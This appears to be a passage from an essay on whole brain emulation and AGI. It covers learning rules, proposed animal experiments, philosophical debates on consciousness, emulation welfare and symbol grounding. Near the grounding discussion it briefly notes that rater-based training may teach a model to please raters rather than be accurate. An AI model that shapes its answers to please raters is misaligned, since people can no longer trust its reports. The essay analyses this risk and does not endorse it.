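Researchers could instead compare scans of animals that have learned a task with scans of animals that haven't. They would need many animals in each group, because brains also differ for reasons unrelated to the task. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, and mammals surely differ much more. With enough animals, these accidental differences would average out, leaving the effects of learning. That would be very expensive at present, since checking the first version of the earlier female fly connectome took 33 person-years.

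Neurons in a dish are easier to work with because a laboratory can stimulate them in a chosen pattern, stop after a minute, an hour or a day, and measure their molecules. The measurement still destroys the cell, but the laboratory can use similar cells in another dish for the next one. A million measurements might cost around $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, and neurons in a dish may not learn as they would in a brain. Simulating a synapse's molecules on a computer is an alternative, but it currently costs at least a thousand times as much per measurement.

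Scans with fMRI or EEG are no substitute, since they are far too coarse to tell one learning rule from another.

Januszewski and Jain describe a study led by Columbia University of the elephantnose fish, which senses its surroundings with electricity. The team mapped a part of the hindbrain that helps the fish predict incoming sensations, and combined the wiring with other information about how the circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. A static map can evidently help explain learning if researchers already know a good deal about the circuit, but they don't know that much about most of the human cortex.

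Learning rules are probably much the same from person to person, just as cell types are. If so, researchers would have to work them out only once, and each later emulation would need only a scan of that person's connections.

### A particular person or any capable mind

How much detail is enough also depends on the goal. A generic emulation would be enough for AGI, but a copy of a particular person would have to keep changing as that person would have changed.

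The effects of drugs suggest what small errors in an emulation's learning rules might do. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with forming new memories, but people taking either can still talk, reason and recognise their friends. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be like someone who takes such a drug every day for the rest of their life. It would start as a recognisable copy and gradually become a different person. Relatives might find this change unacceptable even if an employer never noticed it.

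Brain injuries also suggest that general abilities can survive a lot of damage, since some patients who lose large pieces of brain tissue can still think and speak. This gives some support to the view that simple models could work, as does a fly model that feeds correctly with identical neurons. But injury is an imperfect comparison, because the cells that remain still work properly, while in a bad emulation every cell is slightly wrong. Errors in the same direction, such as thresholds that are all a little too low, could make the whole network fire or go silent.

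Building AGI without having to preserve a particular person can remove the need for data on that person's synapses, but it can also increase the need for data on how brains learn. Someone who wants AGI could copy an adult brain or build a generic one and let it learn from the beginning. The adult copy needs accurate synapses because they hold its knowledge, though it could be of some use even with poor learning rules. The generic brain doesn't need anyone's synapses, but its learning rules must be good enough to take it from infancy to competence. An error in those rules that would barely affect an adult copy could stop a generic brain from ever learning to talk.

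A copy of a skilled adult whose neural connections can't change might still qualify as AGI by some standards. Today's language models also have fixed connections after training, and they manage long tasks by keeping the relevant text in their context window. An emulated lawyer who couldn't form lasting memories could keep notes, as some people with severe amnesia do. But people with amnesia still have all the faster kinds of plasticity, which help them follow a conversation. An emulation without those might lose track of a conversation within seconds or minutes. It would also be poorly suited to the tasks that distinguish general intelligence from expertise, such as learning a job that nobody has done before.

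### An experiment that could settle it

In these studies, the wiring and the activity nearly always come from different animals. Randi and colleagues, for example, compared signals from 113 worms with wiring diagrams of other worms, so some of the disagreement between the two could reflect differences between individuals. Researchers also usually test a model at only one level of detail, without checking how slightly more or less detail would change the results.

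Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual, in animals small enough to measure completely. They suggest the worm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. Such data could allow a decisive experiment on how much biological detail a copy must keep.

1. Record nearly every neuron in a living animal while it senses, moves and learns a simple task. Switch individual neurons on and off to see what each one influences.
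2. Preserve the same brain, map all its connections, and label the main receptors and neuropeptides.
3. Build a series of models. The first has only the wiring and identical simple neurons. Each later one adds a single kind of detail, such as the size of each synapse, then receptor types, then neuropeptides, then glia, and finally a learning rule.
4. Test every model on recordings that played no part in building it, including the responses to switching neurons on and off. Run the same tests with scrambled wiring and with another animal's wiring.

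An animal doesn't respond identically twice, so the best possible score is roughly how well one half of its recordings predicts the other half. If the first model gets close to that score, Andregg is right about that species, and much of the planned molecular work is unnecessary. If scores keep rising as detail is added, Turaga is right, and scanning teams can use the point where the scores level off to decide what to measure.

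Researchers need a separate test of whether a copy can learn. They could train half of a group of animals to avoid a smell, scan them all, and give the scans to a team that doesn't know which animals were trained. If models built from the scans avoid the smell only when the original animal did, the scans have captured a memory. The team could then train the models to avoid a second smell and see whether they learn as quickly as living animals do. This second step would identify models that reproduce the old memory but cannot form new ones.

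Some of the necessary data now exist. Google's team has released a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, with activity and structure from the same larval zebrafish. It is also preparing a dataset with Harvard that covers the wiring and molecular types of a whole zebrafish brain. Nobody has yet combined activity, wiring and molecules for the whole brain of one animal. A larval zebrafish's brain is also much simpler than a person's. If simple models failed in the fish, they would be very unlikely to work in people, but a success would justify repeating the experiment in part of a mouse's cortex, where much more of the wiring comes from learning.

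## Whether a digital computer can do what a brain does

Even a brain simulation that captured every biological detail that matters would be a program running on a digital computer, and some philosophers and scientists think no such program could do everything a brain does. Some doubt that it would behave intelligently, for example by solving problems and learning new jobs. Others doubt that it would understand anything or be conscious, in the sense of having subjective experiences.

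Only the doubts about behaviour bear on whether emulation could produce AGI, because an emulation that felt nothing but could do most people's jobs would still be AGI.

### Approximating a brain step by step

The case that a copy would behave like the original starts from physics. Neurons obey physical laws, and a computer can approximately solve the equations for those laws by advancing in small time steps. For example, the simple neuron described earlier starts at −70 millivolts and receives a steady current. After 10 milliseconds its exact voltage is −58.20. A program that updates the voltage every millisecond gets −57.96, and one that updates it every tenth of a millisecond gets −58.17, which is ten times closer. If every process that affects the brain's output works like this, a program can match the brain as closely as the available computing power allows. A brain controls speech and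 movement through signals to the muscles, so a program that got those signals right would talk and act as the person does.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, points out that digital computers can't exactly reproduce processes that vary continuously, involve randomness or magnify tiny differences without limit. A digital copy of a brain would therefore drift from the original. This matters little for AGI, because brains are noisy, and a person put in the same situation twice wouldn't produce identical neural spikes. The copy only has to do things the person might have done. Similarly, weather models can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but they can still simulate realistic weather.

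Seth also describes biological processes that would be hard to build in silicon. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes seem to protect the cell from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which ties a neuron's firing to its metabolism. These are good reasons to expect a crude copy to behave differently from a brain. But a simulation can include a spreading gas or a cell's metabolism as extra variables, so these processes mainly increase the computing power it needs. It is not yet known how many such details matter in practice, but experiments on small animals could settle this.

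### Penrose's argument from mathematics

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could match human behaviour even in principle. His 1989 argument uses a theorem by Kurt Gödel, which applies to any set of mathematical rules that a computer could follow, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that such rules can't prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can still see that the statement is true, so human understanding can't consist of following such rules. He concludes that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He later suggested that this process involves quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons.

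The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true *if* the rules are free of contradictions, and a computer can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are free of contradictions, and nobody could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a human brain. People also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so an accurate program for a mathematician would probably do the same, and Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

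The physics behind Penrose's argument is also doubtful. The argument requires a process that no computer can even approximate, and no known law of physics clearly provides one. Most physicists also expect the brain's warmth to destroy quantum states long before they could affect a neuron.

The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude makes Penrose's argument less relevant to AGI, because computers can evidently do some of the hardest mathematics people have attempted without whatever he thinks they lack. The proof doesn't refute him, since he never denied that computers can produce formal proofs. But if he were right, conventional AI would have the same limitation as brain simulation, because it also runs on digital computers.

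### The argument from energy

Another objection is that arguments from computability ignore energy. The Turing machine, the mathematical model behind digital computers, has an infinitely long tape and no power supply, but real brains and computers use energy at every step. The amount they use depends on what they are made of, so information processing depends on its substrate, the physical material that carries it out. The argument concludes only that the substrate makes an important difference in many real cases, and it isn't a strict deduction.

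A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 GPU can draw about 700 watts, so the 20,000 GPUs assumed earlier for one emulation would draw 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times as much as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1,400 an hour. That is seven times what the senior professional costs, but small compared with the $40,000 an hour for renting the GPUs.

Digital computers use more energy than brains partly because they have to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that a program gives the same result on any machine. Seth thinks brains are too efficient to work that way and probably rely on the particular properties of their cells. Chips that work more like neurons could use less energy. One IBM chip runs a million simple artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts, so 86,000 of these chips would match the brain's neuron count on about 6 kilowatts, though with much simpler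 neurons and far fewer connections.

An animal couldn't eat enough to power a brain that used 14 megawatts, but a company can buy that much electricity. High energy use is therefore a good reason to expect emulations to be expensive, but only weak evidence that they couldn't behave intelligently.

### Searle's water pipes and simulated storms

The best-known argument that a program can't have a mind comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for handling Chinese symbols, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions and get back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

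Some AI researchers replied that the program might simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is essentially whole brain emulation. Searle answered by imagining a man who operates a huge network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. After the man turns the right valves, Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone objects that the man and pipes together understand it, Searle replies that the man could memorise the whole network and work through it in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

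Searle thinks the simulation copies the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to cause mental states. He compares it to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. He says it is an empirical question whether a system with a different chemistry could also produce a mind.

The water pipe example is persuasive mainly because the system is hard to imagine properly. If the man turned one valve a second, he would need more than five million years to turn 170 trillion of them once each, so intuitions about such a system are weak evidence. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, adds that it seems just as strange for a mass of neurons to produce consciousness, even though it does.

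The standard reply to the argument that a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet, which appears in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really does add. Simulating something produces the real thing if the thing is itself a computation, and neither comparison can settle whether a mind is one. Intelligent behaviour is easier to classify as something a simulation can really produce, because a bridge designed by a simulated engineer would stand up as well as the same bridge designed by a living one.

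Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to make the disagreement more precise. A weather model represents a storm only because people read its numbers as wind and pressure. But a machine could have internal states that really affect one another as the brain's do, including when something disturbs them. If consciousness depends on that causal organisation, a machine that has it is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim that any existing computer qualifies, but they argue that anyone who denies that an emulation is conscious should identify what it lacks.

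### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers offers the main positive argument that a copy would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips, each responding to every input exactly as the neuron did, until your whole brain is silicon. Every part does the same job as before, so your behaviour never changes.

If the silicon brain isn't conscious, your experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between a rich inner life and none. Or it could have faded. In that case, halfway through, you might be watching a basketball game and praising the players' bright red uniforms while seeing only a dull pink. You would be thinking clearly and paying attention, but you would be wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing. Chalmers finds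 it much more plausible that your experience never changed.

He then imagines a switch that transfers control between a small part of your brain and a silicon duplicate. If the material affected experience, flipping the switch back and forth might make an apple look red, then blue, then red again without your ever noticing, which seems even harder to believe.

Critics reply that the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on living cells, replacing the cells would change it, and people sometimes fail to notice changes in their experience. The chips may also be impossible to make. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organisation. Chalmers accepts that if no chip could do a neuron's job, his principle wouldn't apply to silicon.

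I think this leaves Chalmers with a good argument about chips wired together like neurons, and a weaker one about emulations.

On a GPU, the same circuits update thousands of simulated neurons in turn. Some theorists think this matters a great deal. Chalmers doesn't, and he extends his argument to a single clerk who keeps written records of every neuron's state.

### Seth's case for living matter

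Seth defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Some of those predictions concern the inside of the body, such as heartbeat and blood chemistry, and serve mainly to keep the body alive. Seth thinks emotions and the basic feeling of being a self come from this regulation of the body.

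Single cells also need to stay alive, and they continually rebuild themselves from raw materials. A computer doesn't do this, and its program can move to another machine unchanged. Seth argues that what a living cell does can't be clearly separated from what it is. A simulation of the brain's predictions would leave out the living process they serve.

Seth presents this as a reason for doubt rather than a proof, and he accepts that life may not need to be carbon-based. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Seth's view has limited consequences for AGI because he treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does. A sufficiently accurate simulation could therefore count as intelligent, though he leaves open that some biological forms of intelligence may be too hard to simulate.

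### Integrated information theory and digital hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT), which ties consciousness to physical cause and effect. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Supporters of IIT calculate Φ for a computer's physical components, such as its transistors, and ignore the software.

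*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes four interconnected logic gates that form a single system with some integrated information (Φ). A simple computer made of 117 gates can reproduce everything those four gates do, but the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero because it breaks down into separate fragments. The fragments would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. *Consciousness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to a detailed simulation of a human brain, and compares it to a simulation of a star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer running it.

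Under integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness doesn't require biology. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a physical causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the way people are. An emulation might therefore be conscious on brain-like chips but not on GPUs, even if it behaved identically on both.

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) argues that integrated information theory (IIT) commits its supporters to the fading experiences that Chalmers considers implausible. IIT is also hard to test. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) accepts that a system whose signals only run forwards, and which therefore has no integrated information, can reproduce any behaviour of a conscious system. Both systems would give the same reports about their experiences, so those reports can't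 show which one is conscious.

### What each view predicts

| View | Would an accurate emulation on GPUs behave like a person? | Would it have a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the brain's causal organisation |
| Searle | It could | Not just by running the program |
| Seth | Probably, at least approximately | Probably not |
| IIT | It could | No |
| Penrose | No, it would lack some mathematical insight | No |

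Only Penrose predicts a definite difference in behaviour, and his argument is the weakest of the five. The others disagree about what, if anything, the emulation would experience. An employer could therefore test whether an emulation did its job well without knowing which of them was right. An emulation's claim to be conscious wouldn't settle the dispute, because an accurate copy of a person would say that whether or not it was conscious.

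### Why it still matters whether an emulation can suffer

If emulations can feel, building and using them could cause great harm. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with Emma, an imaginary emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Her early versions work badly, and their mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, her makers trick her into believing she has escaped, to see what she will do. When they dislike her choices, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and try again. They induce fear and anxiety whenever she has thoughts they don't want her to have. For office work, they keep resetting her to a moment when she believes she has just returned from a holiday. For research, they create copies that exist only long enough to solve one part of a problem.

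Most of this would be plainly wrong if anyone did it to a human. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim that treating an emulation well is impossible.

The story's scale is far beyond present hardware. Emma goes through about 10 million years of experience in just under two years. At five times human speed, that would take about a million copies running at once, on some 20 billion H100s. But the wrongs in the story don't depend on that scale, because a single emulation could suffer from a badly set parameter during its first test. Projects that began with mice would face a version of this problem long before anyone copied a person.

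Developers can't avoid the issue by choosing one theory of consciousness. If IIT is right, running an emulation on ordinary GPUs would prevent it from suffering, but if Chalmers is right, the choice of hardware would make no difference. Wrongly assuming that an emulation is conscious could be just as serious. Someone who let a company destroy their brain to scan it, expecting to wake up as an emulation, would simply have died if the emulation had no experiences.

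## Whether general intelligence needs senses and a body

An emulation would be of little use if it didn't know what its words referred to, whether or not it had feelings. Searle's man in the Chinese room can answer a question about horses without knowing that it is about horses. In 1990 Stevan Harnad turned this into the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a machine's symbols could have a meaning of their own. He wanted meaning that was not "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

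Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word they look up is defined by more characters, which they then have to look up too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes this as a merry-go-round, since the learner never gets from the characters to the things they stand for.

A learner must know some words by other means before dictionary definitions can teach the rest. Suppose a dictionary defines *hot* as "not cold" and *cold* as "not hot". A reader who knows neither word can't learn them from these definitions, but one who knows *not* and has learned *hot* by touching a stove can learn *cold*. Similarly, anyone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a definition what a zebra is. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a learner must know in some other way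 before definitions can supply all the others.

Harnad proposed that basic symbols get their meaning from the senses. He would tie each symbol to the patterns that objects produce on the senses and to the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. This link is called sensory grounding. If general intelligence requires it, human brains have something that text lacks, which would be a reason to start from the brain.

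### The case that thought needs senses

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) traces the idea that thought requires the senses back to Aristotle, who wrote that the soul never thinks without an image. The modern form of this idea is a research programme called grounded cognition. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, its supporters hold that concepts get their meaning from being embedded in the senses and other systems through which people deal with the world.

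In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this to language models with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut or a tree, so Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult.

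Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so the octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what text-trained models could do. Its remaining claim, that the answers mean nothing until a person reads them, is much harder to test.

Harnad still holds a version of that claim. In *Language writ large*, he writes that language models completely lack the grounding that connects people's words to the world, and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints built into human language at scale. But if he is right, a machine can get very far without grounding, so grounding matters less for AGI than it first appears.

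### Chalmers's pure thinkers

Chalmers argues that a being could think without ever having had senses. He asks readers to imagine a *pure thinker*, a being with no senses, no bodily feelings and no mental imagery. It might judge that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Because the idea seems coherent, Chalmers takes such a being to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't.

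Chalmers considers several arguments that thought requires senses. One is based on some psychologists' view that every concept is partly made of sensory representations. He replies that this is plausible for the concept *red* but not for *two*, and that evidence about how people think can't rule out other kinds of mind.

A pure thinker, with no senses, body or other connection to the world, couldn't fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *loud*, or know what it is to dance. It couldn't think about Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect it to him. A text connection would let it think about Obama, since most people also know about him only from what others have said or written, but its understanding of *red* would remain partial.

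The argument that such a mind is possible is convincing, but it doesn't follow that anybody knows how to build one. Chalmers himself thinks that a human born with no working senses would very likely never become able to think.

Engineers can ask the easier question of whether senses improve thinking. Chalmers found surprisingly little evidence of this in GPT-4, a 2023 model with a text-only version and a version that also accepted images. The two versions scored the same or nearly the same on most standardised exams. However, those exams were designed for people who can read, so the scores are weak evidence of whether vision helps with jobs that involve looking at things.

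### Grounding at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even a model trained only on text can be grounded. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding and think only one of them solves Harnad's problem. This is *referential* grounding, which is whatever makes a word or an internal state about something in the world. Linking the word *dog* to a stored picture of a dog isn't enough, because that doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs.

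One proposal, based on philosophical theories of mental content, sets two conditions for an internal state to represent a thing. First, the state must carry information about the thing because the thing helped to cause it. Second, learning or evolution must have given the state the job of representing that thing, so that it can be wrong. For example, evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex because they fire when an edge is in view. If one fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error.

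Language models meet the first condition through people. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can still think about it because a chain of testimony leads back to someone who has. A model trained on human writing is one more link in that chain. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to training in which human raters reward truthful answers, which they think gives the model the function of describing the world correctly.

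That second step is weaker. Raters reward what they believe or find convincing, so the training may instead give the model the job of pleasing raters. Training scored by actual results would be better evidence. Whether a program runs or crashes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and developers now train models on many tasks like this.

Their theory also leads them to the odd conclusion that CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, probably isn't referentially grounded, because nothing in its training gives it the function of representing the world accurately. Many people would say that CLIP has a better claim to know what a dog is than a model trained only on text.

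### How well models rate the smell of a flower

Experiments can show which parts of human knowledge models pick up without senses, though they can't settle what *about* means. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared how four models and people rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

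People and models rated each word on 18 scales. Seven measure properties that aren't tied to a particular sense, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, such as smell. The other five measure how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hand or the torso.

People differ in such ratings, so the researchers compared a model's agreement with individual people against people's agreement with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no good evidence that the model agreed less.

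| | Scales | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues found that models did best on the general scales and worst on movement. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, and for 26% between PaLM and Gemini. The researchers conclude that images probably helped.

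But training on images can't fully explain why GPT-4 came closer to human ratings than GPT-3.5. Human ratings for taste are almost unrelated to those for vision, with a correlation of 0.01. Yet GPT-3.5 was far below the human standard on taste, while GPT-4 was about level with it despite never having tasted anything. Gemini had trained on images and video and didn't reach the standard even for vision. The models also differed in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues had little information about how they were trained.

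Some of the gap may also be easy to close. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes another study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. This suggests that much of the relevant information was already in the models but didn't affect their output the way it affects people's ratings. All four models in the original comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

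Qiu (2025) reports that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone, and that their structure resembles patterns of brain activity. But a model could learn from text which things are similar and still be poor at judging how much smell matters to the concept of a flower.

Xu and colleagues mention another reason the senses may matter. GPT-3, an earlier model, learned from text that would take a person 20,000 years to read. Children learn to talk from far less language, and what they see and touch probably helps. The senses may therefore be an efficient way to acquire concepts without being the only way. A company that already has the text gains less from this efficiency.

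### What people blind from birth know about sight

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand, much as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). This contradicts John Locke, who thought that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, adds that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green.

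In an earlier study described by Inverse, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups did equally well in most cases. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that while both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. Language evidently conveys large differences in size better than small ones.

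In another study covered by the same paper, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they didn't find colour important and didn't use it when asked to sort them into groups. Language models may likewise have some of the right information but not bring it up when a person would. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 models differed considerably from people when asked to list the properties of abstract concepts. Yet the researchers found features related to the senses, inner feelings and social life inside the two models they examined.

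These studies show that people can understand a sense they have never had, but not that people could do without senses altogether, because the blind participants could hear, touch and move. They learned about colour from other people, in conversations about objects they could often hold.

### Models that see badly

Most leading models now accept images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. For example, the models had to count the coffee mugs in the foreground with no steam rising from them, and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

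The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Some fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time if its errors are independent. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

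Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses, and the 73% doesn't measure how often models misread pictures in ordinary use. When allowed several attempts, the five best models solved at least one question in every group of variants, so they generally had the ability but used it unreliably.

Other tests have found larger failures. The tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) require scanning a picture or tracing a path through it. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of 85 questions right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions, also found that models were consistently weak at things people find easy.

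A few of the mistakes seem to come from a lack of physical experience. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling ploughs, with a question about whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are visibly taut, but three leading models answered on every attempt that they were slack. Anyone who has pulled a heavy object on a rope would find this question easy. But Elorian picked the example to illustrate a failure, and a model might learn to recognise a chain under load from enough video.

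These failures matter for AGI because much ordinary work involves looking at things. They are poor evidence that a model's words are meaningless, since a model that miscounts mugs can still describe what mugs are for, how to make one and why hot coffee steams. Claude could help prove the Riemann hypothesis while models of its generation were getting simple pictures wrong. Conventional AI can clearly reason abstractly without seeing reliably, however the two abilities are connected in people.

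### What an emulated adult would bring with it

A scan of an adult brain would capture the results of a lifetime of sensing. The person learned the word *dog* partly from real dogs, which changed their synapses, and a good scan would copy those changes. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the word *dog* would presumably refer to dogs when the copy used it, for the same reason it did when the person used it. The copy should also be able to picture red without a camera. It would therefore start with the kind of grounding that Harnad says language models lack, which is an advantage of emulation over training on text.

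A brain emulation would need input to keep working normally. A person lying in a dark, silent room can still feel their breathing, their heartbeat and the floor, but an emulation without a simulated body would receive no signals from any nerve. People can start to hallucinate after a long time with little to see or hear, so a complete absence of input would probably be worse.

The body can be simple. For office work, an emulation might manage with a quiet virtual room, a chair, a screen and a keyboard, plus simulated breathing, heartbeat and posture. Even a realistic body would need far less computing power than the brain model. The hard part is getting the signals right, because a person's brain would expect much richer feedback from its body than Eon's simulated fly receives.

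Cases of restored sight suggest what might happen if an emulated brain received the wrong sensory signals. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight after gaining vision. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who had very little or no sight before treatment. Afterwards they could tell objects apart by sight but couldn't match them to objects they knew by touch. An emulation with unfamiliar artificial eyes might be just as confused, at least until it learned to use them.

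### Bringing up an emulated infant

A generic emulation that started as a newborn would not require copying anyone's memories, but someone would have to raise it. It would need a body to move, objects to drop and people who responded to it. The studies of blind people suggest that a child can grow up without an entire sense and still become a fully capable adult, but nobody knows how much more could be missing.

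At the $40,000 an hour estimated earlier, 18 years of computing would cost about $6.3 billion:

18 years × 8,766 hours × $40,000 ≈ $6.3 billion.

If the same GPUs could run the emulation at five times human speed, the highest speed that seemed possible earlier, childhood would take 3.6 years and the cost would fall to about $1.3 billion. Adding GPUs to speed it up would save time but not money. Human carers can't talk or play that fast, however, so AI would have to do most of the parenting, and an AI that could raise a child well would already be close to general intelligence.

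The developers would need only one successful upbringing, because they could copy the adult afterwards. But they might need many attempts, and would have to start again from birth each time they corrected the learning rules.

### A perfect recording of someone else's senses

The recordings route raises a different difficulty, because the network would learn from other people's perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a closely matching thought experiment in which a brain implant called a sensorigraph records everything its owner senses and every movement they make. Millions of people receive one at birth. Engineers then train a network to predict what comes next in the recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word.

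The network would link the word *football* to the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg. This would give it a great deal of sensory grounding, but it would never have kicked a ball. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it would have no more direct access to the world than a language model does, since both learn from records that people left behind. They place the two on a continuum, where the sensorigraph network has much more information about the world's structure.

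Someone who agrees with Harnad could insist that a system must connect its symbols to things through its own senses, so no recording would be enough. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, a recording can supply the causal link, but the network would still need training in which it could be right or wrong about the world. Brain data is not a special source of meaning on either view.

The thought experiment also makes a stronger case for external sensors than for brain scans. The sensorigraph records sensory input and movement, and cameras, microphones, sensor gloves and motion trackers could already capture much of this from outside the body.

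Brain data might have more to offer on experiences that begin inside the body, such as hunger, nausea and pain, which cameras can't film. *The Grounding Gap* cites work suggesting that people rely more on inner bodily feelings to understand emotion words than to understand other abstract words. Brain recordings from people who were hungry or frightened could therefore contain information that pictures and text leave out. However, cheaper sensors for heart rate, breathing and sweating might capture some of that information, and people also write about their feelings at length.

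### Cameras and robots

According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle thinks that adding cameras and microphones to the Chinese room would not solve the problem, because the man inside would receive their signals as further symbols, "just more Chinese". The same objection would apply to brain recordings, which also reach the computer as numbers, so it gives no reason to prefer them to cameras and microphones or the reverse.

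A robot has one advantage over a network trained on recordings, because it can learn from the results of its own actions, such as reaching for a cup and missing. A recording of a person reaching for a cup can show where the network's prediction differed from what the person did, but not what would have happened if the prediction had been carried out.

In a 2020 experiment described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Hill and colleagues used this kind of feedback in a virtual world. An agent explored a room, looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "dax". The researchers then moved everything and told the agent to pick up a dax, rewarding it only if it chose the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words referred to things in that world.

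Having a body isn't enough by itself. In SayCan, a robotics project, a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The model never learned from whether the robot succeeded, so on one view the robot's body did nothing to ground the model's words. A robot that learns from its own failures would meet that view's conditions for grounding far more directly than a network trained on brain scans, without surgery or a scanner.

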